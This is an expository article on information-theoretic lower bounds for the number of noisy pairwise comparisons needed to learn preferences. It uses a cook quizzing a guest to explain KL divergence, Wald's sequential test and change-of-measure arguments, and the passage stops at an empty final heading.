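# How many noisy pairwise comparisons are needed to learn preferences: information-theoretic lower bounds

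## What does it mean to learn a preference from noisy comparisons?

Learning a preference from noisy comparisons means finding out what someone prefers by asking which of two options they like better, when some of the answers are wrong. Results on this task are either upper bounds, which give the number of questions a particular method needs, or lower bounds, which give a number of questions below which no method can work reliably.

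Suppose a cook wants to know which of ten meals a regular guest likes best. The cook asks the guest to choose between two meals at a time, such as lasagne and curry, because marks out of ten would not be much use. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, gives taste in food as one example of a quality that has no natural scale but is easy to compare in pairs. The guest has a definite order of preference, but one answer in four is wrong because of haste or a slip of the tongue. The cook wants to name the favourite and be right at least nine times in ten.

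If every answer were right, the cook could find the favourite in nine questions by keeping a current champion and comparing each remaining meal with it. With one answer in four wrong, a favourite that starts as champion has only a (3/4)⁹ chance, about 7.5%, of winning all nine comparisons.

The obvious fix is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) uses this method as its baseline. If the cook asks each question 19 times, the majority answer is wrong about 0.9% of the time, so the chance that any of the nine majority answers is wrong is at most about 8%. This meets the target but takes 171 questions. A better strategy could surely use fewer, and the lower bounds limit how far the number can fall.

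### The questions and the errors

A noisy comparison, or query, is a question of the form "do you prefer A to B?" whose yes-or-no answer may be wrong. The noise rate ρ is the probability that it is wrong; for the guest, ρ = 1/4. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a model in which ρ is the same for every pair. The gap Δ is the distance between the probability of a correct answer and 1/2, so here Δ = 1/2 − ρ = 1/4.

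By convention, the noise rate is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the answers carry no information. If the rate is above 1/2, a learner who knows this can reverse every answer to bring it below 1/2.

We assume that each time a question is repeated, the error in the answer is independent of earlier errors. Majority voting works only because of this assumption. A guest who misremembers the curry violates it by giving the same wrong answer every time.

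Feige and colleagues also distinguish two noise models. In the first, each answer is wrong with probability exactly ρ. In the second, an adversary picks any error probability up to ρ for each question. They prove their lower bounds for the first model, but the bounds also hold for the second, harder one because the adversary can always choose ρ.

### Where the problem comes from

Alfréd Rényi posed an early version of this problem in *Egy információelméleti problémáról* ("On a problem of information theory", 1961), which imagines a mechanic looking for the one faulty part in a machine by testing groups of parts with unreliable instruments. A doctor making a diagnosis is in a similar position, as is a player of Bar-Kochba, the Hungarian game of twenty questions. Rényi's heuristic was that singling out one of n possibilities takes log₂ n bits of information, while an answer with noise rate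 ρ supplies at most 1 − H(ρ) bits, where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio, log₂ n / (1 − H(ρ)), turned out to be close to the number of questions actually needed when n is large.

Stanisław Ulam later proposed a similar game independently, and *The Interval Liar Game* (Doerr, Lengler and Steurer) reports that most researchers on such games long credited him with inventing them. In Ulam's version, the answerer lies on purpose but only a limited number of times (*Searching with Measurement Dependent Noise*, 2016). If only one lie is allowed, asking a question three times reveals the true answer with certainty. Independent random errors, however, never allow certainty, so the learner has to accept some chance of a wrong result. Elwyn Berlekamp and Michael Horstein developed the random version as a communication problem. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) describes the correspondence,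 in which the unknown item is a message and each query is one use of a noisy channel.

Feige and colleagues extended the random-error model from searching to sorting and finding the maximum. They found that repeating every question, which multiplies the number of comparisons by a logarithmic factor, is necessary for some tasks but not for others, such as finding the best of N items. In 2009, two papers, one by Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims and the other by Yue and colleagues, brought comparisons into machine learning as "dueling bandits". Their standard example was a search engine that learns from clicks which of two ranking methods its users prefer. In this setting, the probability of an answer differs from pair to pair, and every poor option the system shows while learning counts against it.

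### Choosing, stopping and answering

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) describes a method as three rules: a sampling rule that picks the next question, a stopping rule that ends the questioning, and a recommendation rule that gives the result. Each rule may use only the answers so far and the learner's own coin tosses.

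An adaptive method uses earlier answers to choose its next question and to decide when to stop. *On the Theory of Random Search* (Rényi, 1965) makes the same distinction between "predetermined" and "sequential" strategies. The cook's ten meals make 45 pairs, and a list of questions fixed in advance has to include all of them. Any two meals could be the favourite and the runner-up, and if the list leaves out that pair, no other answer can show which of the two comes first. An adaptive cook can drop the unpopular meals early and use the remaining questions to compare the contenders.

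The stopping rule makes the number of questions random. Suppose the cook is comparing only lasagne and curry, and asks the same question in rounds of two until both answers in a round agree. In each round, both answers are right with probability 9/16 and both wrong with probability 1/16. Otherwise they cancel, and the cook starts another round. The cook therefore reaches the wrong conclusion one time in ten. The average run takes 1.6 rounds, or 3.2 questions, but about one run in twenty takes more than six questions.

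This is the fixed-confidence setting. The learner sets the error probability δ, the highest chance of a wrong final output it will accept (here 0.1), and measures the expected number of queries. The expected number a task requires is its sample complexity. In the fixed-budget setting, the learner sets the number of queries and measures the error probability instead. A cook who asks five questions about lasagne and curry and goes with the majority answer is wrong 10.4% of the time, so the flexible rule is slightly more accurate with an average of 3.2 questions than the rigid rule is with five.

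Flexible stopping does not always reduce the number of samples needed. Kaufmann and colleagues recall a classical result for two bell-shaped distributions, where the learner knows the two averages but not which distribution has which. In that case, sequential stopping cuts the sample size to a quarter for small δ. They prove that this advantage disappears when the averages are unknown and the distributions are bell-shaped with known variances. For a pair of yes-or-no distributions with unknown averages, the fixed-budget problem needs fewer samples. A bound on the sample size for one problem therefore does not carry over to the other without a separate argument.

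### Correct on every instance

A cook who always announces lasagne, without asking any questions, is right with probability 1 if the guest likes lasagne best. No method can do better for that guest, so any useful lower bound has to exclude this one.

We can do so by requiring a method to be correct on more than the case at hand. An instance is one possible state of the world: the guest's true order of preference, together with the answer probabilities it implies. Ten meals have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, each of which gives one instance at a given noise rate. A method is δ-correct if its output is right with probability at least 1 − δ on every instance of a stated class. Kaufmann and colleagues call the same condition "δ-PAC". The cook who always announces lasagne is right with probability 0 on any instance where the favourite is curry, and so is not δ-correct for any δ below 1.

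Correctness on average is too weak a requirement, because a cook can meet it without learning anything about a particular guest. If nineteen in twenty guests prefer lasagne to curry, a cook who always guesses lasagne will be right about that pair 95% of the time.

A lower bound counts the queries a method makes on one instance, such as the one where lasagne is the favourite, but the method has to be correct on every instance. Even when lasagne is the favourite, the cook has to ask questions, because the cook doesn't know this beforehand and the same method would have to give a different result if the favourite were curry.

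### What a lower bound rules out

A lower bound for this problem limits how few queries a method can make, in expectation, on a given instance if the method is δ-correct on a class of instances that includes it. The bound applies to every such method, including those not yet invented, because the proof uses only the definition of δ-correctness and the probabilities of the answers, not how a method chooses its questions.

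An upper bound covers only the method it analyzes, and it can be loose because the method asks more questions than necessary or because the analysis overestimates how many the method needs. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a guarantee for majority voting in which each of n questions is repeated log(n/δ)/Δ² times. For the cook's nine comparisons, this formula gives 72 repetitions each, using natural logarithms, while an exact calculation gives 19. Neither figure shows that the cook needs close to 171 questions (nine comparisons repeated 19 times), since another method might need far fewer.

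A lower bound proved for one class of instances need not hold for a narrower class. If a cook knows that the guest is vegetarian, fewer preference orders are possible, and a bound proved for all orders need not apply. Zhu and colleagues give a quantitative example. Nihar Shah and Martin Wainwright had proved that non-adaptive methods need on the order of K³ log K comparisons among K items, but about K² log K suffice when the noise rate is fixed and the same for every pair. The two results are consistent because Shah and Wainwright's proof relies on instances where the noise differs between pairs, which the fixed-rate class excludes. A bound proved for a narrow class does apply to any method that is δ-correct on a wider class containing it, because that method is also δ-correct on the narrow class.

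The number of comparisons needed also depends on what the learner has to output. Zhu and colleagues note that lower bounds for finding out which of K switches is on do not apply to finding out whether any of them is on.

### Pairs as arms

The tools for proving such bounds come from the theory of multi-armed bandits, named after the slot machine. An arm is an action that the learner can repeat, with a random result each time. In the traditional problem the result is a reward, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible while learning which arm has the highest average.

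In bandit terms, each of the cook's 45 pairs of meals is an arm. Asking "lasagne or curry?" returns "lasagne" with probability 3/4 if the guest prefers lasagne and with probability 1/4 otherwise. There is no payoff, so a question about two meals the guest dislikes counts the same as a question about two favourites. Bandit theorists call this pure exploration, and it needs different methods from collecting reward. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a result that strategies built to collect reward do poorly at identifying the best arm from a fixed number of samples, roughly because they sample the other arms too little.

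An "arm" here is a pair of meals, but in writing on dueling bandits it is usually a single option, so ten meals would be ten arms. At a fixed noise rate, every pair has an average of 3/4 or 1/4, and the cook learns the preference from which pairs have which average, not by finding the arm with the highest one. Theorems about finding the best arm therefore do not apply directly, though the inequality behind many of them does.

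### How much evidence one answer carries

That inequality needs a measure of how quickly answers tell two instances apart. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Given two distributions P and Q, take a result x, form the log-likelihood ratio log(P(x)/Q(x)), and average it over results that really come from P. For yes-or-no results with success probabilities a and b, this is

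d(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

with natural logarithms.

Suppose the guest prefers lasagne, and the cook is weighing that against the possibility that the guest prefers curry. The answer "lasagne" is three times as likely in the first case as in the second, so it adds log 3, about 1.10, to the evidence for lasagne. The answer "curry" takes the same amount away. The first happens three times in four and the second once in four, so the average gain per question is

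d(3/4, 1/4) = (3/4) log 3 − (1/4) log 3 = (1/2) log 3 ≈ 0.55.

For a general noise rate ρ, the same sum gives d(1 − ρ, ρ) = (1 − 2ρ) log((1 − ρ)/ρ). This divergence falls quickly as the answers get noisier. At ρ = 0.4 it is 0.081, so a guest who errs two times in five gives about a seventh as much evidence per answer as one who errs one time in four. When the gap Δ = 1/2 − ρ is small, the divergence is close to 8Δ², so halving the gap divides the evidence per answer by about four.

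Divergence adds across independent answers, so asking about the same pair ten times gives ten times the divergence of asking once. Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence. For example, d(3/4, 1/2) is about 0.131, while d(1/2, 3/4) is about 0.144. The first argument is for the distribution that actually generates the answers.

The same function also measures how much the learner's output depends on the true preference. With δ = 0.1, a δ-correct cook choosing between the two meals announces lasagne with probability at least 0.9 if the guest prefers it, and at most 0.1 if the guest prefers curry. Measured by d, the distance between those two probabilities is at least d(0.9, 0.1) ≈ 1.76. The change-of-measure lemma of Kaufmann and colleagues links that distance to the evidence the guest's answers must supply.

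## How many noisy answers settle a single comparison?

When there is only one pair to compare, the link between evidence and reliability has a short proof. Suppose the cook asks "lasagne or curry?" as many times as needed and knows the guest's noise rate ρ. Then the expected number of questions of any δ-correct method is at least

d(δ, 1 − δ) / d(ρ, 1 − ρ).

The numerator is the evidence needed to reach an error probability of δ, and the denominator is the average evidence in one answer. With ρ = 1/4 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.65/0.549, or about 4.8 questions.

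### Evidence as a random walk

The cook can keep a running total of the log-likelihood ratio between the two instances, lasagne preferred and curry preferred. Each "lasagne" adds log((1 − ρ)/ρ) and each "curry" subtracts the same amount, so the total depends only on the lead, meaning how many more answers one dish has than the other. At ρ = 1/4, a lead of two for lasagne gives a total of 2.20, whether after two questions or twenty.

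If the guest does prefer lasagne, the total is a random walk with an upward drift, and its mean step is the familiar divergence

d(ρ, 1 − ρ) = (1 − 2ρ) log((1 − ρ)/ρ).

Near ρ = 1/2 the first factor is 2Δ and the logarithm is about 4Δ, which gives the approximation 8Δ².

After a fixed number of questions, the expected height of the walk is that number times the mean step. Wald's identity extends this to flexible stopping: the expected height at the stopping time is the expected number of questions times the mean step. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, derive it for this walk by subtracting the mean step after every question. What remains is a fair game, with an expected gain of zero at each turn, and stopping early or late cannot change that expectation as long as the expected number of turns is finite. (If a method's expected number of questions is infinite, it satisfies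 any lower bound anyway.)

### From evidence to a bound

We still have to show how high the walk must be, on average, when a cook using a δ-correct method stops. Let a be the probability that the cook announces lasagne when the guest prefers lasagne, and b the probability that the cook announces lasagne when the guest prefers curry. Because the method is δ-correct, a ≥ 1 − δ and b ≤ δ.

Take the runs that end with "lasagne", and write L for the final height of the walk. Among these runs, in the instance where the guest prefers lasagne, the average of e^(−L) is exactly b/a, because e^(−L) is the factor that converts the probability of a run in one instance into its probability in the other. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so L averages at least log(a/b) over these runs. By the same argument, L averages at least log((1 − a)/(1 − b))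 over the runs that end with "curry". Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

E[L] ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) = d(a, b) ≥ d(1 − δ, δ).

By Wald's identity, the left side equals E[τ] · d(ρ, 1 − ρ), where τ is the number of questions. Dividing by d(ρ, 1 − ρ) gives the bound. (The divergence between δ and 1 − δ is the same in either order.) The proof holds however the cook decides when to stop. The next section covers the general lemma for many arms, which adds the same kind of evidence over several pairs.

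The table gives the bound for δ = 0.05 and the number of answers that two methods use. The first is a sequential test that stops once one option leads by a set number of answers, and the second is a majority vote over a fixed number of answers. Both have an error probability of at most 0.05.

| Noise rate ρ | Evidence per answer | Lower bound | Sequential test: lead, expected queries | Majority vote: number of queries |
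|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.758 | 1.5 | 2, 2.4 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.549 | 4.8 | 3, 5.6 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.081 | 33 | 8, 37 | 67 |
| 0.45 | 0.020 | 132 | 15, 136 | 269 |

The bound is much more sensitive to the noise rate ρ than to the allowed error probability δ. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.45 halves the gap between ρ and 1/2 and multiplies the bound by four. At ρ = 1/4, the bound is 4.8 questions for δ = 0.05, 8.2 for δ = 0.01 and 12.5 for δ = 0.001, so each further tenfold reduction in δ adds only about 4.2 questions.

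### Wald's test reaches the bound

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test. The tester sets an upper and a lower threshold for the likelihood ratio and keeps sampling until the ratio reaches one of them. For the cook, this means asking until one dish leads by a chosen number of answers.

When ρ = 1/4 and the test stops at a lead of three, any run that ends with lasagne three ahead is 3³ = 27 times as probable if the guest prefers lasagne as if the guest prefers curry. By symmetry, a correct result is 27 times as probable as a wrong one, so the error probability is 1/28, or 3.6%. The preferred dish finishes three ahead with probability 27/28 and three behind with probability 1/28, so its average final lead is 2.79. Each question adds 1/2 to that lead on average, so the test takes 5.57 questions on average. The lower bound for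 δ = 1/28 is (26/28) log 27 / 0.549, which is also 5.57.

The match is exact because Jensen's inequality in the proof becomes an equality when L has the same value on every run with the same result, as it does for a test that stops at a fixed lead. The cook's earlier rule of asking in rounds of two is the same test with a lead of two, so it also meets the bound exactly.

Leads are whole numbers, though, so the test cannot match every δ exactly. For δ = 0.05 at ρ = 1/4, a lead of two is too unreliable and a lead of three is more reliable than necessary. The cook can mix them, choosing a lead of two with probability 2/9 and a lead of three otherwise. That gives an error of exactly 5% and an average of 5.04 questions, against a bound of 4.82. Gu and Xu's version of the test starts with a probability of 1/2 for each preference, updates by Bayes' rule after each answer, and stops when either probability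 reaches 1 − δ. This amounts to rounding the required lead up to the next whole number. Zhu and colleagues estimate that rounding adds about 1/(1 − 2ρ) questions, which is two at ρ = 1/4. Rounding hardly matters at ρ = 0.45, but at ρ = 0.1 it accounts for most of the difference between the bound of 1.5 questions and the test's average of 2.4.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error probabilities as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. So if the cook knows ρ, no rule with error probabilities as low needs fewer answers on average than stopping at a lead of three.

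### Answers with almost no noise

When the noise rate is below δ, the bound drops below one question. For δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01 it is 0.59. A simpler argument gives a better bound in this case. A cook who asks nothing can only guess, and however the cook randomizes the guess, it is wrong at least half the time for one of the two possible guests. The cook must therefore ask at least one question with probability 1 − 2δ or more, so the expected number of questions is at least 1 − 2δ = 0.9.

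At ρ = 0 the divergence is infinite. A guest who never errs and prefers lasagne cannot answer "curry", so one answer rules out one of the instances, and the lower bound falls to zero questions. Kaufmann and colleagues exclude this case from their lemma by requiring that every answer possible in one instance is also possible in the other. For tasks with many items, Zhu and colleagues cover it by adding a second term to their bounds. For some tasks, this term reflects the need to ask about every item at least once.

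### Why a vote of fixed size costs more

In the last two rows of the table, the majority vote takes about twice as many questions as the sequential test. As δ shrinks, the ratio rises towards four.

A vote of n answers goes wrong when half or more of them are wrong, although each is wrong with probability only ρ. For large n, the chance of this shrinks roughly like e^(−nC), where

C = d(1/2, ρ) = −(1/2) log(4ρ(1 − ρ)).

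This C is the Chernoff information between the two answer distributions. It is the divergence from a third distribution to either of the two, where the third is chosen to make both divergences equal. Here the third distribution is a fair coin. For small gaps C is about 2Δ², so the vote needs about log(1/δ)/(2Δ²) questions, while Wald's test needs about log(1/δ)/(8Δ²). At ρ = 1/4, the limiting ratio of the vote's question count to that of Wald's test is 0.549/0.144, or 3.8.

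With Wald's test, the cook stops when the evidence reaches about log(1/δ). With a vote of the size just given, the cook ends with evidence of 8Δ²n = 4 log(1/δ) on average. The vote has to be long enough for an unlucky run to come out right, so a typical run continues long after the answer is clear. With Wald's test, the cook asks extra questions only in the unlucky runs.

At ordinary error levels, sequential testing reduces the sample by much less than a factor of four. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving exactly in the limit of small gaps, where the random walk becomes a continuous Brownian motion. Sequential testing saves 46% of the sample at δ = 0.1, 51% at δ = 0.05, 58% at δ = 0.01 and 64% at δ = 0.001. A saving of 70% requires an error probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and 74% requires about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The saving is never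 below 36%, so flexible stopping is well worth using when the noise rate is known, but for most practical purposes it halves the number of questions.

### When the noise rate is unknown

So far the cook has known ρ, which is a strong assumption for a real guest. If the cook knows only that ρ is below 1/2, a δ-correct method has to be right on every instance in a larger class.

Suppose the guest prefers lasagne and errs one time in four, so that "lasagne" comes back 75% of the time. With a known noise rate, the only alternative was a guest who says "lasagne" 25% of the time. Now the alternatives include a guest who prefers curry but errs 49% of the time, and so says "lasagne" 49% of the time. That guest is much harder to rule out. The alternative only has to cross 1/2, and it can lie as close to 1/2 as we like, so the divergence in the denominator falls to

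d(1 − ρ, 1/2) = log 2 + ρ log ρ + (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

This is Rényi's 1 − H(ρ), the information in one noisy answer, measured in nats instead of bits. At ρ = 1/4 it is 0.131, which raises the bound for δ = 0.05 from 4.8 questions to about 20.

For small gaps, d(1 − ρ, 1/2) is about 2Δ², a quarter of the earlier value, because the nearest alternative is now at distance Δ instead of 2Δ and divergence grows with the square of distance. When the cook doesn't know the noise rate, the bounds for the four rates in the table are 7, 20, 132 and 529 questions. Even for a guest who never errs (ρ = 0, where the divergence is log 2), the bound is 3.8 questions, because a few identical answers could also come from someone who is nearly indifferent.

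Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a general form of this principle for one-sided tests, which must eventually stop if a given hypothesis is false and may stop with probability at most α if it is true. The expected sample size is at least log(1/α) divided by the smallest divergence from the true distribution to any distribution the hypothesis allows. The result requires independent samples from one fixed distribution, but no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

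Not knowing ρ also removes the advantage of flexible stopping over a fixed vote. For small δ, a δ-correct cook needs at least about log(1/δ)/0.131 questions at ρ = 1/4, while the vote needs slightly fewer, about log(1/δ)/0.144. This agrees with the result of Kaufmann and colleagues for two yes-or-no arms. However, the cook has to know the noise rate to choose the size of the vote. A vote of nine is reliable enough for a guest with ρ = 1/4, but for a guest with ρ = 0.45 it is wrong well over a third of the time. The δ-correct cook needs more questions because the guarantee has to hold for both guests.

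### The extra cost of not knowing the gap

The bound of log(1/δ)/(2Δ²) comes from comparing the true guest with one alternative at a time. A cook who doesn't know the gap has to be ready for every possible gap, and so needs slightly more answers. Chen and Li (2015), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*, study the problem of deciding whether an unknown average lies above or below a known threshold, here 1/2. If the gap is known, a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ² is enough for any fixed δ. They recall Farrell's 1964 theorem that, if the gap is unknown, every δ-correct method needs on the order of (1/Δ²) log log(1/Δ) samples for some arbitrarily small gaps.

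Farrell relied on the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a random walk without drift strays over time. Agrawal and colleagues give a proof by counting. Applied to the cook, it goes roughly as follows. Imagine N guests who all prefer lasagne, each with a much smaller gap than the one before, and one more guest who very slightly prefers curry. Suppose a method needed only c/Δ² questions on average at every gap, for some constant c.

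For each of the N gaps Δ, the method would have to stop, at least half the time, within a window of question counts around 1/Δ². The basic bound rules out stopping much earlier, and the method's average number of questions is too low for it to stop much later often. If the gaps are far enough apart, the windows do not overlap.

Suppose the method is now run on the guest who prefers curry very slightly, whose answers are almost those of a fair coin. Change of measure shows that the method falsely announces "lasagne" within any given window with probability at least about (1/4)e^(−4c). The windows are separate, so these probabilities add up to at least about (N/4)e^(−4c). This total must not exceed δ, but it will if c stays fixed and N is large enough, so c has to grow like log N. Since N, the number of well-separated scales between 1 and Δ, grows roughly like log(1/Δ), c must grow roughly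 like log log(1/Δ).

The extra factor, log log(1/Δ), is small. It is 1.5 at a gap of one in a hundred and 2.6 at one in a million, and log(1/δ) outweighs it when δ is very small. The factor also cannot apply at every gap. Chen and Li point out that a method can be fast at infinitely many particular gaps, in effect by guessing them in advance. They show that such a method must still be slow at some gap in almost every interval between consecutive powers of e.

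Some methods achieve this rate. *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin* (2020) describes one whose expected number of flips is of order (log log(1/Δ) + log(1/δ))/Δ². The number of flips grows as 4^d log(d/δ), where d is the number of halvings needed to reach the true gap. Since d is about log(1/Δ), log d gives the log log term. The paper leaves open whether another algorithm could avoid that term, but Farrell's theorem rules this out for any fixed δ.

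For simpler tests, the number of answers needed includes a log(1/Δ) term instead. The pairwise test in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) stops when the share of answers for one option differs from 1/2 by more than √(log(2n(n + 1)/δ)/(2n)) after n answers. In effect, it divides the allowed error probability δ among all the times it might stop, with δ/(n(n + 1)) for the nth check. *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (2021) keeps a range of answer rates compatible with the data and stops when the range no longer contains 1/2. Its proven bound on the number of questions also includes a logarithm of 1/Δ, and is about 1,670 at ρ = 1/4 and δ = 0.05.

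That guarantee greatly overstates how many answers the rule needs. With δ = 0.05 and all answer rates equally likely at the start, the range after 37 answers excludes 1/2 if lasagne leads by 28 to 9, which is close to the expected split for a guest who errs one time in four. The test that divides its error allowance requires a lead of 33 to 4 by then, and usually takes around a hundred answers with this guest. A cook who knew the noise rate would have stopped once one dish was three answers ahead.

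## Why does the limit hold even when the questions are chosen adaptively?

With one pair, the cook decided only when to stop, but with three dishes the cook also chooses which pair to ask about after each answer. A cook might drop a pair after one discouraging answer, or return to it only when the early answers look promising, and so end up with data very different from a fair sample. The limit still holds because the cook's choices determine how many questions each pair gets, but not how much evidence an answer about that pair provides on average.

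Kaufmann and colleagues express this as an inequality between two instances, the true one and an alternative. For each arm a, let p_a be the probability of a "yes" in the true instance and p′_a the probability in the alternative. Let N_a be the number of times the learner asks about a before stopping. Let G be any event that the record of questions and answers settles by the time the learner stops, such as "the cook announces lasagne", and let P(G) and P′(G) be its probabilities in the two instances. Then

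Σ_a E[N_a] · d(p_a, p′_a) ≥ d(P(G), P′(G)).

The left side is the average evidence that the answers provide against the alternative, and the right side measures how differently the learner behaves in the two instances. The expected counts E[N_a] are averages under the true instance only, so the lemma gives a separate bound for each instance. The lemma requires only that the learner stops with probability 1.

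### Why the choice of questions cancels

Suppose the guest answers wrongly one time in four, and the cook is trying to tell whether the guest's ranking is lasagne > curry > pie or curry > lasagne > pie. The cook asks "lasagne or curry?" and hears "lasagne", then asks "curry or pie?" and hears "curry", then repeats the first question and hears "lasagne" again. The probability of this record is the product of six factors, three for the cook's choices of question and three for the guest's answers. The answers have probabilities 3/4, 3/4 and 3/4 under the first ranking, and 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4 under the second.

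The three factors for the choices are the same in both instances because the cook doesn't know which instance is true. Each choice can depend only on the record so far and perhaps on a coin toss. The factors for stopping and for announcing a result match for the same reason. All these factors cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, leaving 3 × 1 × 3 = 9. The 1 comes from the answer about curry and pie, a pair on which the two instances agree.

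The log-likelihood ratio of any record is therefore a sum over the answers alone, however complex the rule for choosing the questions. The cancellation would fail if the choices used outside knowledge of the guest, for example if a friend of the guest suggested which pair to ask about.

### Splitting the evidence by pair

Each time the cook asks about arm a, the answer adds d(p_a, p′_a) to the log-likelihood ratio on average. This average doesn't depend on why the cook asked, because the new answer is independent of the earlier ones. By Wald's identity, applied to each arm separately, the expected total is Σ_a E[N_a] · d(p_a, p′_a), the left side of the lemma.

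Selective questioning gains nothing. For example, a cook might ask "lasagne or curry?" until the guest first says "curry", and then drop the pair. Although every record ends with "curry", a guest who prefers lasagne gives, on average, three answers of "lasagne" and one of "curry". The average evidence for lasagne is therefore 2 log 3, about 2.20, the same as from four answers at the usual 0.549 each.

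Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, obtain the same sum from the chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence between the two distributions of the record after t + 1 questions equals the divergence after t questions plus the expected divergence between the two answer distributions for the next arm chosen. The divergence starts at zero, so adding these terms over all the questions shows that the left side of the lemma is the KL divergence between the two distributions of the complete record.

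### Reducing the record to one event

The last step uses the fact that reducing data to a summary cannot increase the divergence between two distributions (the data-processing inequality). If the cook asks about lasagne and curry three times, the divergence between the two possible guests is 3 × 0.549, or about 1.65. If the cook keeps only the majority answer, which is right 84% of the time, the divergence falls to 1.16 because the cook no longer knows whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1.

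The event G is a summary of this kind, with only two values. Its divergence is d(P(G), P′(G)), which cannot exceed the divergence of the complete record. This proves the lemma. The Jensen step in the previous section served the same purpose for a single pair.

Garivier and colleagues show that we can replace the event in the inequality with any number between 0 and 1 calculated from the record, such as the share of questions the cook asks about one pair. The number's two expected values then replace the two probabilities. This makes the inequality useful for studying how a method divides its questions among pairs, as well as what it finally announces.

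### How to derive a bound

The lemma turns the search for a lower bound into a routine:

1. Fix the true instance, and pick an alternative with a different right answer.
2. Pick an event that a δ-correct method must make likely in the true instance and unlikely in the alternative. The usual choice is that the method announces the answer that is right in the true instance. The right side of the lemma is then at least d(δ, 1 − δ).
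3. Find the arms whose answer probabilities differ between the two instances. The others have zero divergence and drop out.
4. Solve for the expected number of questions about the arms that changed.
5. Repeat with alternatives that change other arms, and add the results.

Suppose the guest's order is lasagne, curry, pie, the noise rate is a known 1/4, and the cook wants to name the favourite with δ = 0.05. Swapping lasagne and curry makes curry the favourite and changes only that pair, so the cook must ask about it at least 4.8 times on average, the same as if there were no other dishes. Moving pie to the top changes two pairs, pie against lasagne and pie against curry, so the cook must ask at least 4.8 questions on average across those two pairs. Neither of them is the lasagne–curry pair, so the cook needs at least 9.6 questions on average in all.

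The main skill is choosing alternatives that change few pairs. Reversing the whole order also gives a new favourite, but it changes all three pairs and so shows only that the total is at least 4.8. We can add the bounds from different alternatives only if they change different pairs. The order curry, pie, lasagne changes the lasagne–curry pair too, so adding its bound to the first one would count the questions about that pair twice.

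A simple method takes 13.4 questions on average, which is fairly close to 9.6. The cook compares lasagne and curry until one leads by three answers, then compares the winner with pie until one leads by four. The two tests are wrong with probabilities 1/28 and 1/82, which add up to less than 5%.

### Small error probabilities

Papers often replace d(δ, 1 − δ) with a simpler expression from Kaufmann and colleagues:

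d(δ, 1 − δ) ≥ log(1/(2.4δ)).

The constant 2.4 makes the inequality true for every δ. The exact value falls furthest below log(1/δ) near δ = 0.32, where the difference is 0.87, just under log 2.4 ≈ 0.88. As δ shrinks, the exact value approaches log(1/δ), so for small δ the simpler form understates the evidence needed by almost 0.88, or about 1.6 questions at ρ = 1/4.

Older and more familiar inequalities also connect divergence with reliability, but they can give much weaker bounds. They use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a δ-correct method, the distance between the two distributions of the record is at least 1 − 2δ, because the probability of announcing the first answer differs by at least that much. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance above by √(KL/2), so the evidence must be at least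 2(1 − 2δ)².

This quantity never exceeds 2. Canonne (2022) points out in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* that Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once the divergence passes 2, because its upper limit on the total variation distance is then above 1, and that distance is always at most 1. For the cook with one pair and ρ = 1/4, Pinsker's inequality can never show that more than 3.6 questions are necessary, even for an error probability of one in a billion. The bound it gives depends only on the difference between two probabilities, so it barely rises when the chance of a correct answer improves from 98% to 99.9%, although each halving of the chance of error takes roughly the same amount of extra evidence.

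The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, from 1978, avoids this problem because it bounds the total variation distance by √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is below 1 for every finite divergence. Rearranging it shows that the evidence must be at least log(1/(4δ(1 − δ))). The table compares the evidence each inequality requires.

| Error probability δ | Exact d(δ, 1 − δ) | log(1/(2.4δ)) | Bretagnolle–Huber | Pinsker |
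|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| 0.05 | 2.65 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| 0.01 | 4.50 | 3.73 | 3.23 | 1.92 |
| 0.001 | 6.89 | 6.03 | 5.52 | 1.99 |

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber up to a divergence of about 1.594, and looser beyond it. Here the crossover comes at an error probability of about 5.4%. Canonne illustrates the difference by telling a fair coin from one with bias ε, with an allowed error probability of δ. Pinsker's inequality shows that the number of tosses must be at least on the order of 1/ε², whatever the value of δ. Bretagnolle–Huber gives the correct order, log(1/δ)/ε².

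For a δ-correct method, the exact divergence is still the better choice. Bretagnolle–Huber is looser by up to log 4, or about 1.39, which amounts to 2.5 questions at ρ = 1/4. It is more useful when the number of questions is fixed and the error probability is unknown. In a slightly weaker form, which Kaufmann and colleagues use for their fixed-budget bounds, the error probabilities in the two instances add up to at least ½e^(−KL). If a cook asks five questions about lasagne and curry, the error probability for one of the two possible guests is therefore at least 1.6%. This bound is loose, since the best five-question vote is wrong 10.4% of the time.

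### Using every alternative at once

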